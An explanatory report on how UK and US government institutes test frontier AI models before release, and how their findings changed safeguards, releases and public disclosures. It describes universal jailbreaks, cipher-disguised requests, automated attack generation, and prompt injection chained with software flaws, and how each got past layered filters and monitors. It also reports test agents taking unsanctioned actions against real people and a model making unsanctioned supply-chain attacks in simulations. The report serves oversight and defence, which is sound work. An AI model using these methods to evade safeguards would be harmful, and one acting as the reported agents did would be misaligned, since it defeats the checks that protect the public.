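# How government testing of AI models has affected their release and what is disclosed about them

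## The institutes and the path from a test to a release

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. UK AISI is part of the British science ministry, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or surpass the best existing ones. Only a few companies build them. Testing by someone outside the developer before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing.

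Neither institute approves models the way a medicines regulator approves drugs. Developers submit their models voluntarily, receive the findings in private, and generally decide for themselves what to change and when to release. Outsiders see only the finished product and perhaps a few paragraphs about the testing, so they can't easily tell whether the testing changed the product.

### The two institutes

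Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a review of that year, its director, Adam Beaumont, tied the new name to a clearer and more focused remit. The institute has over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that it had £360 million in government backing, compared with a 2026 budget of about $10 million for CAISI.

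The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the core work stayed largely the same, Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still had no permanent standing in law at that point.

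The body received a third name in November 2026, after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The two remits overlap. CAISI concentrates on demonstrable risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models for security flaws and covert behaviour. UK AISI measures how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It also looks for harmful things a model does without being asked. In September 2026, for example, it published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs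 rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Much of the British work concerns safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use automatic filters to block dangerous questions or answers, monitor how people use the system, and ban accounts that abuse it. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these defences. Many jailbreaks work only on a particular question, and a developer can tolerate a few of those. A universal jailbreak is more serious because one method gets the model to comply with all or nearly all of a set of forbidden requests. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

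Specialists look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. The New York Times watched four of UK AISI's experts try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it supplied a list of materials and a recipe. According to the newspaper, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

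### The voluntary agreements

The institutes get access to models through a series of agreements. At Bletchley in November 2023, several governments and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing, and by May 2024 the AI Security Institute was reporting "real engagement" from the companies. On 29 August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the two earlier deals (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). With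 these additions, all five major American developers had agreed to voluntary testing.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that the institute announced on the same day as CAISI's new agreements.

The Trump administration kept testing voluntary when it finalized the details of a new set of cybersecurity tests in August 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results.

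### From access to publication

A test begins when a developer agrees to provide a model. UK AISI lacks the capacity to evaluate every model, so it chooses which ones to ask for by estimated risk, using clues such as the amount of computing power that went into training. It can't force a developer to agree. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described it as having no legal power to compel access and depending on developers' goodwill. Access was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It resumed after 17 days.

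The developer also decides which version of the model the testers get. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one that later goes on sale. Testers often also want a reduced-refusal version (developers usually call it "helpful-only"), which declines fewer harmful requests. They want it because when a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, they learn nothing about how well it could have answered.

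OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% on a set of questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI in October 2024, lists what the institute wants from developers. Besides a reduced-refusal version of the model, it asked for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best. It also wanted the developer's own test results so that it could calibrate its work. The company decides how much of this to provide in each case. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute's researchers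 do not get information about how the top models are trained. In the US, NIST said that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but that statement does not specify how often.

Once the model arrives, the institute runs the test, and here the choice of methods is its own. UK AISI writes its experiments and even drafts its report in advance, so that it can start at once. In 2024 it described three tiers of testing, which it regarded as an ideal to work towards:

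| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Attacks and prompts devised for the particular model, with some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

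A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. This takes time, and the developer controls how much time there is before a release. A company that provides its model ten days before launch has largely ruled out the elevated tier, even if the light tier produces a worrying result. To avoid this problem, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar enough to the final one. It called how to define "similar enough" an open scientific problem.

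Test conditions can also differ greatly from those an ordinary customer meets. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. During one exercise on 28 July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The models responsible were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither was on sale in the configuration tested, as Civil Service World noted in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Such a result is good evidence of what a model can do, but weaker evidence of what the released product will do with its filters on.

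The findings then go to the developer in private. UK AISI aims to deliver them early enough for the developer to act on them before release. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." The American institute said in 2024 that it would work closely with its British partner to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Specialists from other US agencies may also take part in CAISI's evaluations, some of which can happen in classified settings. So security officials in either country may learn of a finding that is never made public.

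The developer decides what to do about the findings. It can retrain the model, tighten a filter, delay the launch, limit who gets access, or release the model unchanged. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, stated that it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. It also does not declare models safe or guarantee that its feedback is accurate. CAISI's agreements likewise refer to "voluntary product improvements", although the US government did restrict some releases in June 2026.

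The developer also writes the system card that accompanies a release. If the card includes a government institute's results, the developer has selected and worded them. A card can change after the launch. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health test.

Last, the institute may publish its own report. UK AISI said from the start that it would release only selected results and hold back proprietary and sensitive material. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. The publication lag (the number of days between a model's release and the institute's public report on it) can be several weeks. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations came out on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the model.

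In November 2024, the two institutes published a joint report on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that December they published another on OpenAI's o1. CAISI has since stopped issuing public reports of this kind on American models. The individual model assessments that NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and test.

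## Four kinds of effect and the evidence for each

The findings of a government test can change four things:

1. A safeguard. The developer adds, repairs or redesigns a measure against misuse.
2. A release. The model comes out later, goes to fewer people or stays unreleased. A reassuring result can also bring a launch forward or widen it.
3. The developer's public account. In the system card or elsewhere, the company reports a result, adds a warning or corrects a claim.
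4. The government's own policy or warnings. Officials write a rule or alert companies and the public in a way they otherwise would not have.

In each case the change has to happen because of what the testers found. Social scientists use a method called process tracing to test claims like this about cause in a single case. James Mahoney's article on the method, summarised on the evaluation website BetterEvaluation, separates three things to establish: that an initial event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. For government testing, these are the finding, the change and the link between them. The link is usually the hardest to show, because it depends on decisions that developers make in private.

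Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case with all three parts. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the company's usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness, and it says the discovery prompted the redesign.

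### What does not count

A government can test a model without producing any of these effects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets out indicators for comparing AI governance, has separate entries for pre-deployment assessment arrangements, records of testing or mitigation, and actual suspensions or restrictions. Separating them makes sense because a testing arrangement can run for years without leading to any restrictions.

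Credit in a system card is also not an effect. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments names UK AISI, CAISI and the independent evaluator METR among the organisations that have tested its models. This tells readers that tests took place, but not what anyone found. Such limited disclosure is common. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and sometimes don't name them at all. The developer's public account changes only if the company tells readers something of substance that came from the test.

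Even a published result can mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to state whether the results came from a version other than the released one, and whether they left tests of earlier versions unreported. If a card reports one reassuring score and omits several worrying ones, the test has changed what is disclosed but given the public a false impression.

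The easiest mistake is to assume that a test caused any change that follows it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he delayed it because the company's own misuse classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) were not good enough for a more capable model. If a government institute had tested the model a week earlier, an outsider could easily have assumed that the test caused the delay.

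*Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them. The order changed who could use the models, but a government order is not itself a test finding. It is an effect of testing only if officials issued it because of test results, which requires separate evidence.

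Government testing seems to have changed what one official warning said about AI cyberattacks, but not the advice it gave. In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders in April 2026, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) described the growing ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks. They cited UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They also cited the institute's new estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The ministers said the steps they recommended, such as certification under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, were the same ones recommended against traditional cyber threats.

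Natalie Black of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, linked to the same UK AISI evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. The link shows that Ofcom used the evaluation. It is weaker evidence that the evaluation prompted the letter, because Black also referred operators to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and to the ministers' letter.

### A scale of evidence

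The evidence that a finding changed something comes in five grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing alone | The change came after the test | Something else may have caused it |
| Anonymous sources in the press | Someone who may have inside knowledge connects the two | Readers can't judge the source or what the source saw |
| A statement by the developer or the institute alone | A named body stands behind the claim | The speaker has an interest and picks the details |
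| Matching statements by both | Two bodies with partly different interests agree | One may only be repeating the other |
| A document or a retest that shows the change | Outsiders can check the change itself | The reason for the change may still be unclear |

Timing is more useful for ruling out claims about cause than for proving them. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* calls this kind of condition a "hoop" test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible but which doesn't prove it right. If a developer fixed a flaw on Monday and the institute reported it on Tuesday, the report did not cause the fix. If the report came first, it may have caused the fix, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

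Press reports can add the missing reason, but often secondhand. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote on 25 September that UK AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies, "according to reports". Readers of that article were two steps away from anyone who knew. The article was about access rather than the effect of a finding, but claims about effects reach the public in the same way.

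A statement from a named organisation is better evidence, especially if it is detailed. Beaumont, the director of UK AISI, wrote in December 2025 that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", which isn't enough detail to match a flaw to a fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case more specifically. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for this, but a claim that specifies the product, the flaws and the time taken to fix them is easier to contradict than a general one.

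In the same post, OpenAI reports UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse had become substantially stronger. This counts as a statement by OpenAI until UK AISI publishes the opinion itself.

Matching statements from companies and government institutes are not always independent confirmation. The day after OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in September 2025, AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed them and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed twelve days later. It described security improvements "made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", a clear causal claim, but it also relied on the companies' posts for the specifics. The institutes' endorsements are some evidence, because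 the institutes knew what they had found, but they would be stronger evidence if either institute had described a fix that the companies had left out.

When third parties repeat this claim, they add no new evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) states that the developers used government findings to strengthen their safeguards, but its sources are the same two company posts.

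Documents and retests rank at the top of the scale. The ministers' letter is one such document, because it states the warning and cites the test. For a safeguard, the equivalent would be an institute's own report that an attack that once worked no longer does. Even then, the developer may have had other reasons for the repair. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, so an improvement on a retest could be due in large part to people outside government. BetterEvaluation calls evidence "doubly definitive" when it confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, and notes that evaluators rarely have it.

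Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on a similar principle. At the lowest of their four levels, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors largely accept what the company tells them without verifying it. At the next level, they work for months, draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence, and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. Without that check, a retest of a prototype doesn't show that customers got the repaired version.

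Documents are particularly hard to get in the US. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on the left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Much of the American evidence is therefore likely to stay in the lower grades, whatever the tests achieved.

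The scale is a rough guide, since a newspaper account with several sources and exact dates may be more credible than a vague sentence in a press release.

### Who gains from which story

Developers have a commercial reason to advertise government testing. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the company ZeroDrift, said in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* that once one bank asks whether a model went through federal testing, every vendor's security questionnaire will include the question. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits of its work with the institutes. Developers also benefit from accounts in which testers find a flaw and engineers promptly fix it.

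A company is unlikely to report in its own post that testers found something alarming and it launched the model anyway. Developers also have reasons to play down a real effect. A company that credits the government with a major repair admits that its own staff missed the problem. If it delays a model, it may prefer to present the delay as its own good judgment. Amodei said Anthropic's approach was to show by example that responsible practices are possible, and that message would be somewhat less convincing if a government had asked for the delay.

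UK AISI has to justify its budget, which it puts at £66 million a year. Beaumont included the vulnerabilities it had helped to fix in a list of ten achievements. Ministers also have an interest in justifying the spending. In a UK government announcement of the institute's first trends report, AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Kendall and Jarvis called the institute the most advanced capability of any government for understanding frontier AI.

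The institute's need for access gives it an opposing incentive. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, and UK AISI thanked both developers for in-depth access in its post. An institute that publicly accused a developer of ignoring its findings might get less access next time. The institute also says it is not responsible for release decisions, which gives it a reason not to claim that it stopped or delayed a release.

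CAISI faces similar pressures and also a political one. NIST describes CAISI's task as helping to protect American AI companies from security risks, so cooperative improvements fit that description better than a conflict over a launch. Officials may also be unable to discuss a finding from a classified test.

Anonymous sources may be biased, and readers can't correct for the bias without knowing who the source is. An official may want to look tough, for example, and an employee may want to embarrass a manager or push a policy.

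A real effect might also leave little trace even if everyone is honest. Brundage and colleagues note that audits of this kind let a company fix problems before the results come out. If it does, the published report may describe a model with no serious flaw, and the test will seem to have achieved nothing.

### Three hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when testers find a new flaw and the developer fixes it. Three hypothetical cases are harder.

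A test that finds nothing worrying can still affect a model's release. If an institute tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, finds nothing worrying, and the developer releases the model the next day, the test changed the release only if the developer had been holding the launch until it heard the result. An internal rule, written before the test, that made the launch depend on the outcome would be good evidence of this. A sentence in the system card about the clean result would change the public account whether or not the launch had been on hold, though readers should want to know how long the testers had and which version they used.

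Suppose the institute reports a jailbreak that the developer's own team had found a month earlier, and a fix goes out the following week. If the fix was already on its way, the institute's report changed nothing, even if the company thanks the institute for it. If the flaw was far down a list of repairs and the report moved it to the top, the report got the safeguard repaired sooner, which is a real but smaller effect than discovering the flaw. The dated entry in the company's list of known flaws would mostly settle which of these happened. Outsiders won't usually see such a list, but the testers sometimes can. Anthropic says it gave government red-teamers its documented vulnerabilities.

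Finally, a delay caused by waiting for a test, rather than by a finding, is not one of the four effects. If a developer agrees to wait for a government test and the test takes three weeks longer than planned, the model comes out three weeks late even if it is harmless. Problems at the testing body can cause such waits. After the July 2026 incident with its AI agents, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation work.

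An early finding can delay a release by making the test longer. For example, a worrying score in a quick automated test might lead UK AISI to bring in experts for several more weeks, and the developer might hold the model back until they finish. From outside, this delay looks the same as one caused by a slow test. Telling the two apart requires the dates of the early results and the launch, and an estimate of [what the developer would have done without the test](#).

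## Safeguards changed after government testing in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The two posts are the fullest public descriptions of government findings that led to fixes. They cover CAISI's search for security flaws in a new OpenAI product, UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, and both institutes' attacks on the filters around Anthropic's Claude models. The companies had already released system cards for the models concerned, and comparing these with the posts helps show what the testers found before and after each release.

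### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. The product browses websites, runs code and can read a user's connected accounts, such as Google Drive, so a security flaw in it is more dangerous than one in a chatbot that only writes text. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents found two such flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

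CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections in the product blocked them. After more analysis, the team bypassed those protections by combining the flaws, which were conventional software vulnerabilities, with a technique for hijacking AI agents. This attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* changed one detail of OpenAI's account. In the article, OpenAI's engineers first dismissed the flaws as unexploitable, whereas in OpenAI's account CAISI did so and then revised its opinion. The change makes it look as if government researchers overruled a complacent company.

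CAISI probably found both flaws after the launch. OpenAI says that early access to the product helped the CAISI team build an early understanding of how the system worked, and that the team "later red-teamed the released system". OpenAI then attributes the two flaws to "ongoing probing", without saying when they were found. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, doesn't settle the timing. It credits several unnamed cybersecurity organisations with testing the product against prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an AI system reads). OpenAI withholds the details to avoid helping attackers, so it might have left the two flaws out even if it had known about them.

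If CAISI did find the flaws after launch, the repair resulted from government testing, but not from pre-deployment testing. People were already using the product, and early access helped only by preparing the team for its later work.

OpenAI also launched the product with some features restricted. For example, it turned off ChatGPT's memory and limited what the agent could fetch from the internet through its command line. OpenAI's stated reason is the general risk of prompt injection, and it doesn't credit either institute. The only evidence that CAISI's findings led to these limits is that CAISI had the product before launch, and timing is the weakest grade of evidence.

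The evidence for the one-day repair is better, but the details come only from OpenAI. NIST endorsed the company's post without confirming the speed of the repair. OpenAI's account at least doesn't flatter its security staff, since it says finding the flaws "required innovation from CAISI". Somebody else might have found them eventually, and the quick repair suggests they were easy to fix once OpenAI knew about them, so CAISI's main contribution was probably to get them fixed sooner.

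### OpenAI's biological safeguards

The work with UK AISI was longer and is better documented. ChatGPT Agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which the company defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

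OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, banned suspicious accounts, and checked conversations in two stages. A fast filter picked out anything about biology and passed it to a second AI model, the monitor, which assessed whether the content was safe to show. Even if a jailbreak defeated the model's training, the monitor could still block the answer.

UK AISI began attacking these defences in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In each round, its team probed a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for further tests based on UK AISI's findings.

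The first results appeared in the July system card. UK AISI identified seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The early rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards, but the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers to test again. At launch, the testers had not finished checking the patches, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the attacks were fixed. A similar problem arose later with GPT-5.5.

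By September OpenAI was counting more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. It doesn't say whether these include the seven universal attacks, so the two numbers shouldn't be added together. The reports led to three sorts of fix:

- Engineers changed the product itself. UK AISI had found configuration flaws that allowed harmful content to pass in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI made a range of changes to close them.
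- OpenAI corrected the way it enforced its policies.
- It gave its classifiers extra training on particular weaknesses.

OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. It said end-to-end testing was especially beneficial. In this kind of testing, testers attack the whole product as a customer would encounter it. The configuration flaws show why this helps, since a filter that works well on its own can't protect against content that never reaches it.

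### A jailbreak still open when GPT-5 came out

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's trained refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting content in most cases, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this jailbreak "is being patched", and apparently released GPT-5 before finishing the patch.

OpenAI argued in its defence that anyone developing the attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. This is reasonable if the warnings lead to a ban quickly enough, but the card gives no figures on how quickly they do. The September post doesn't mention this jailbreak separately, so it gives no date for when OpenAI finished the patch.

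This is the most informative case in the OpenAI material about release dates. The launch went ahead even though OpenAI knew that government testers had found a way through all the defences. Neither company says that any finding from the 2025 testing delayed a release. OpenAI describes the British testing as a continuing effort to improve its safeguards, not tied to an individual launch. This arrangement makes it easier to keep testing after a release, but it also means that a release can go ahead before a repair is finished.

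The GPT-5 card also contains some evidence about what would have happened without UK AISI, because OpenAI hired or invited several other groups to attack the same model:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses and a possible full bypass that badly degraded the answers |
| 19 contractors with doctorates in biology | About 380 hours | 46 reports, of which three contained practically useful information that the monitor would have blocked |
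| Participants on Gray Swan, a red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports. OpenAI checked 60 examples and judged that none was a real bypass |
| UK AISI | Not stated | One jailbreak past every layer, with several more that defeated only the model's refusals |

On this record, only UK AISI found a way past every layer without making the model's answers worse. This suggests that OpenAI's other outside testers would not have found the weakness before launch, which is better evidence of UK AISI's influence than the order of events. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because UK AISI had much more inside information. But whether it succeeded through skill or access matters little when judging what government testing changed, because either way OpenAI learned of a weakness it would probably have missed otherwise, at least for a while.

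CAISI also tested GPT-5. OpenAI says both institutes evaluated the model's safeguards and its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The card's section on government testing gives findings only from UK AISI, so readers can't tell from it whether CAISI's work led to any change.

### How much the defences improved

Alongside UK AISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards, OpenAI says that towards the end of the intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. So the testers could still break the system, but an attacker would have had to work harder and face a greater risk of getting caught.

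Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI published measurements that would let outsiders check this, such as the hours UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak in May and in August, or the number of warnings each attack set off. The closest available measurement is a test of the monitor, reported in the July ChatGPT Agent card. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI gave no score for the earlier version on the same set. It repeated the 84% figure in the GPT-5 card because it was using the same filter and monitor models and had not tested them again.

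The claim of substantial improvement therefore still depends on OpenAI's own account. The claim is plausible because UK AISI publicly welcomed the post and would presumably have objected if it had seriously misrepresented UK AISI's view. But no published evidence shows how much of the improvement came from UK AISI's reports and how much came from OpenAI's other testing.

### Anthropic's classifiers

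Anthropic's account concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it uses to detect and prevent jailbreaks. They were part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, these protections are narrowly aimed at universal jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than at every trick that works on a single question. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to improve the system quickly when they did.

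The institutes had access to several early versions of the classifiers and to later ones as the company improved them. Anthropic says that government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and it gives five examples:

| Type of weakness | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection against early classifiers | Patched it |
| A universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Restructured the safeguards |
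| Harmful requests disguised with ciphers | Improved its detection systems |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the largest change in either company's post. A patch usually stops one attack and may fail against a small variation of it. A successful redesign would also stop related attacks that nobody had tried yet. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic chose to restructure because the jailbreak was so severe, but Anthropic attributed the decision to the type of weakness and didn't mention severity.

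Anthropic leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check its claim that the discovery prompted the redesign. It doesn't date the discovery or the redesign, say which institute made the discovery, or identify the first model to get the new safeguards. It also reports no retest of the original attack. Anthropic states the causal link clearly, but the institutes have endorsed its statement only in general terms. The company had always planned to keep improving its classifiers, so it might have reached a similar design on its own. The discovery probably affected the timing of the redesign and which weakness the company addressed first.

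The dates of the testing are also unclear. Anthropic wrote in September that the institutes had evaluated its classifiers on models "like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". But Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Opus 4.1 the month before, states that the company had not conducted new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners for that release. The company considered the model only an incremental improvement on Opus 4 and the earlier assessments still relevant.

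Both statements could be true if the institutes tested the filters without assessing the new model's abilities, or if "deployment" in the September post refers to new versions of the classifiers. Anthropic hasn't explained the difference, so the post alone isn't good evidence that either institute tested Opus 4.1 before its release.

The evidence is stronger for Opus 4 itself. Anthropic's system card says the British and American institutes jointly tested the model before deployment, looking at weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and its ability to act autonomously. The section on these outside assessments gives no results and mentions no changes.

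### The access behind the findings

Both companies attribute much of the testers' success to unusually deep access. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, reduced-refusal versions of its models and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It let the testers read the monitor's reasoning and switched off selected defences for them, including account bans. Anthropic provided models with every level of protection from none to full, along with documents on the design of its safeguards and the specific requests they were meant to block. It let testers see its classifiers' scores for each exchange. During critical phases, Anthropic and the testers communicated daily.

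This kind of access helps because layered defences are hard to study from outside. An ordinary user sees only that a forbidden question went unanswered, but a tester can switch the layers off one at a time to find out which one blocked it, and use scores to see how close the attempt came to succeeding. Testers also need accounts that won't be banned after a few attempts, because careful testing can take weeks.

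The same access makes the findings harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these advantages and would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. The repairs may therefore have prevented fewer attacks than you would expect from the number of reports. But attackers can take as long as they like, while UK AISI had about three months between the start of the work and the release of GPT-5.

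OpenAI also supplied the biological questions that the institutes used to test ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. This was practical because the company knew what its filters were meant to block. But a "universal" attack was therefore one that worked across OpenAI's list, and a different list might have exposed different gaps.

AISI confirmed that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The deep access and the general claim of better safeguards therefore count as matching statements on the scale of evidence, but only the companies have reported the particular flaws, fixes and dates.

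### The government's count of vulnerabilities

The British government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), mentioned only fixes made before AI systems are "widely used". Three months later, the AI minister made a broader claim in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question. He said the AI Security Institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Narayan, 2026).

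The minister's statement roughly matches OpenAI's account of the seven attacks it patched before launching ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't fit other public cases. OpenAI was still fixing one of the flaws UK AISI had found when it published the GPT-5 system card, and Anthropic says that government testers found some of its weaknesses after deployment. The December wording is closer to what the companies described, since a developer can fix a flaw after launch but before many people use the system.

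DSIT (2026), the science ministry's annual report and accounts for April 2025 to March 2026, reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite it for their statement that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. The institute's director had earlier used the word "dozens" about its biosecurity work alone.

Dozens of vulnerabilities is a plausible figure, given that OpenAI alone had received more than a dozen reports by September 2025, but it doesn't show much about what the testing changed. The companies have described only a few of these vulnerabilities, even by general type. The count also treats a small configuration error the same as a jailbreak that defeats every defence, and it doesn't separate flaws the developer has fixed from those it has only been told about. The AI Security Institute has found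 vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the total will keep rising as long as testing continues, whether or not safeguards are improving.

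## Fixes that testers could not check before release

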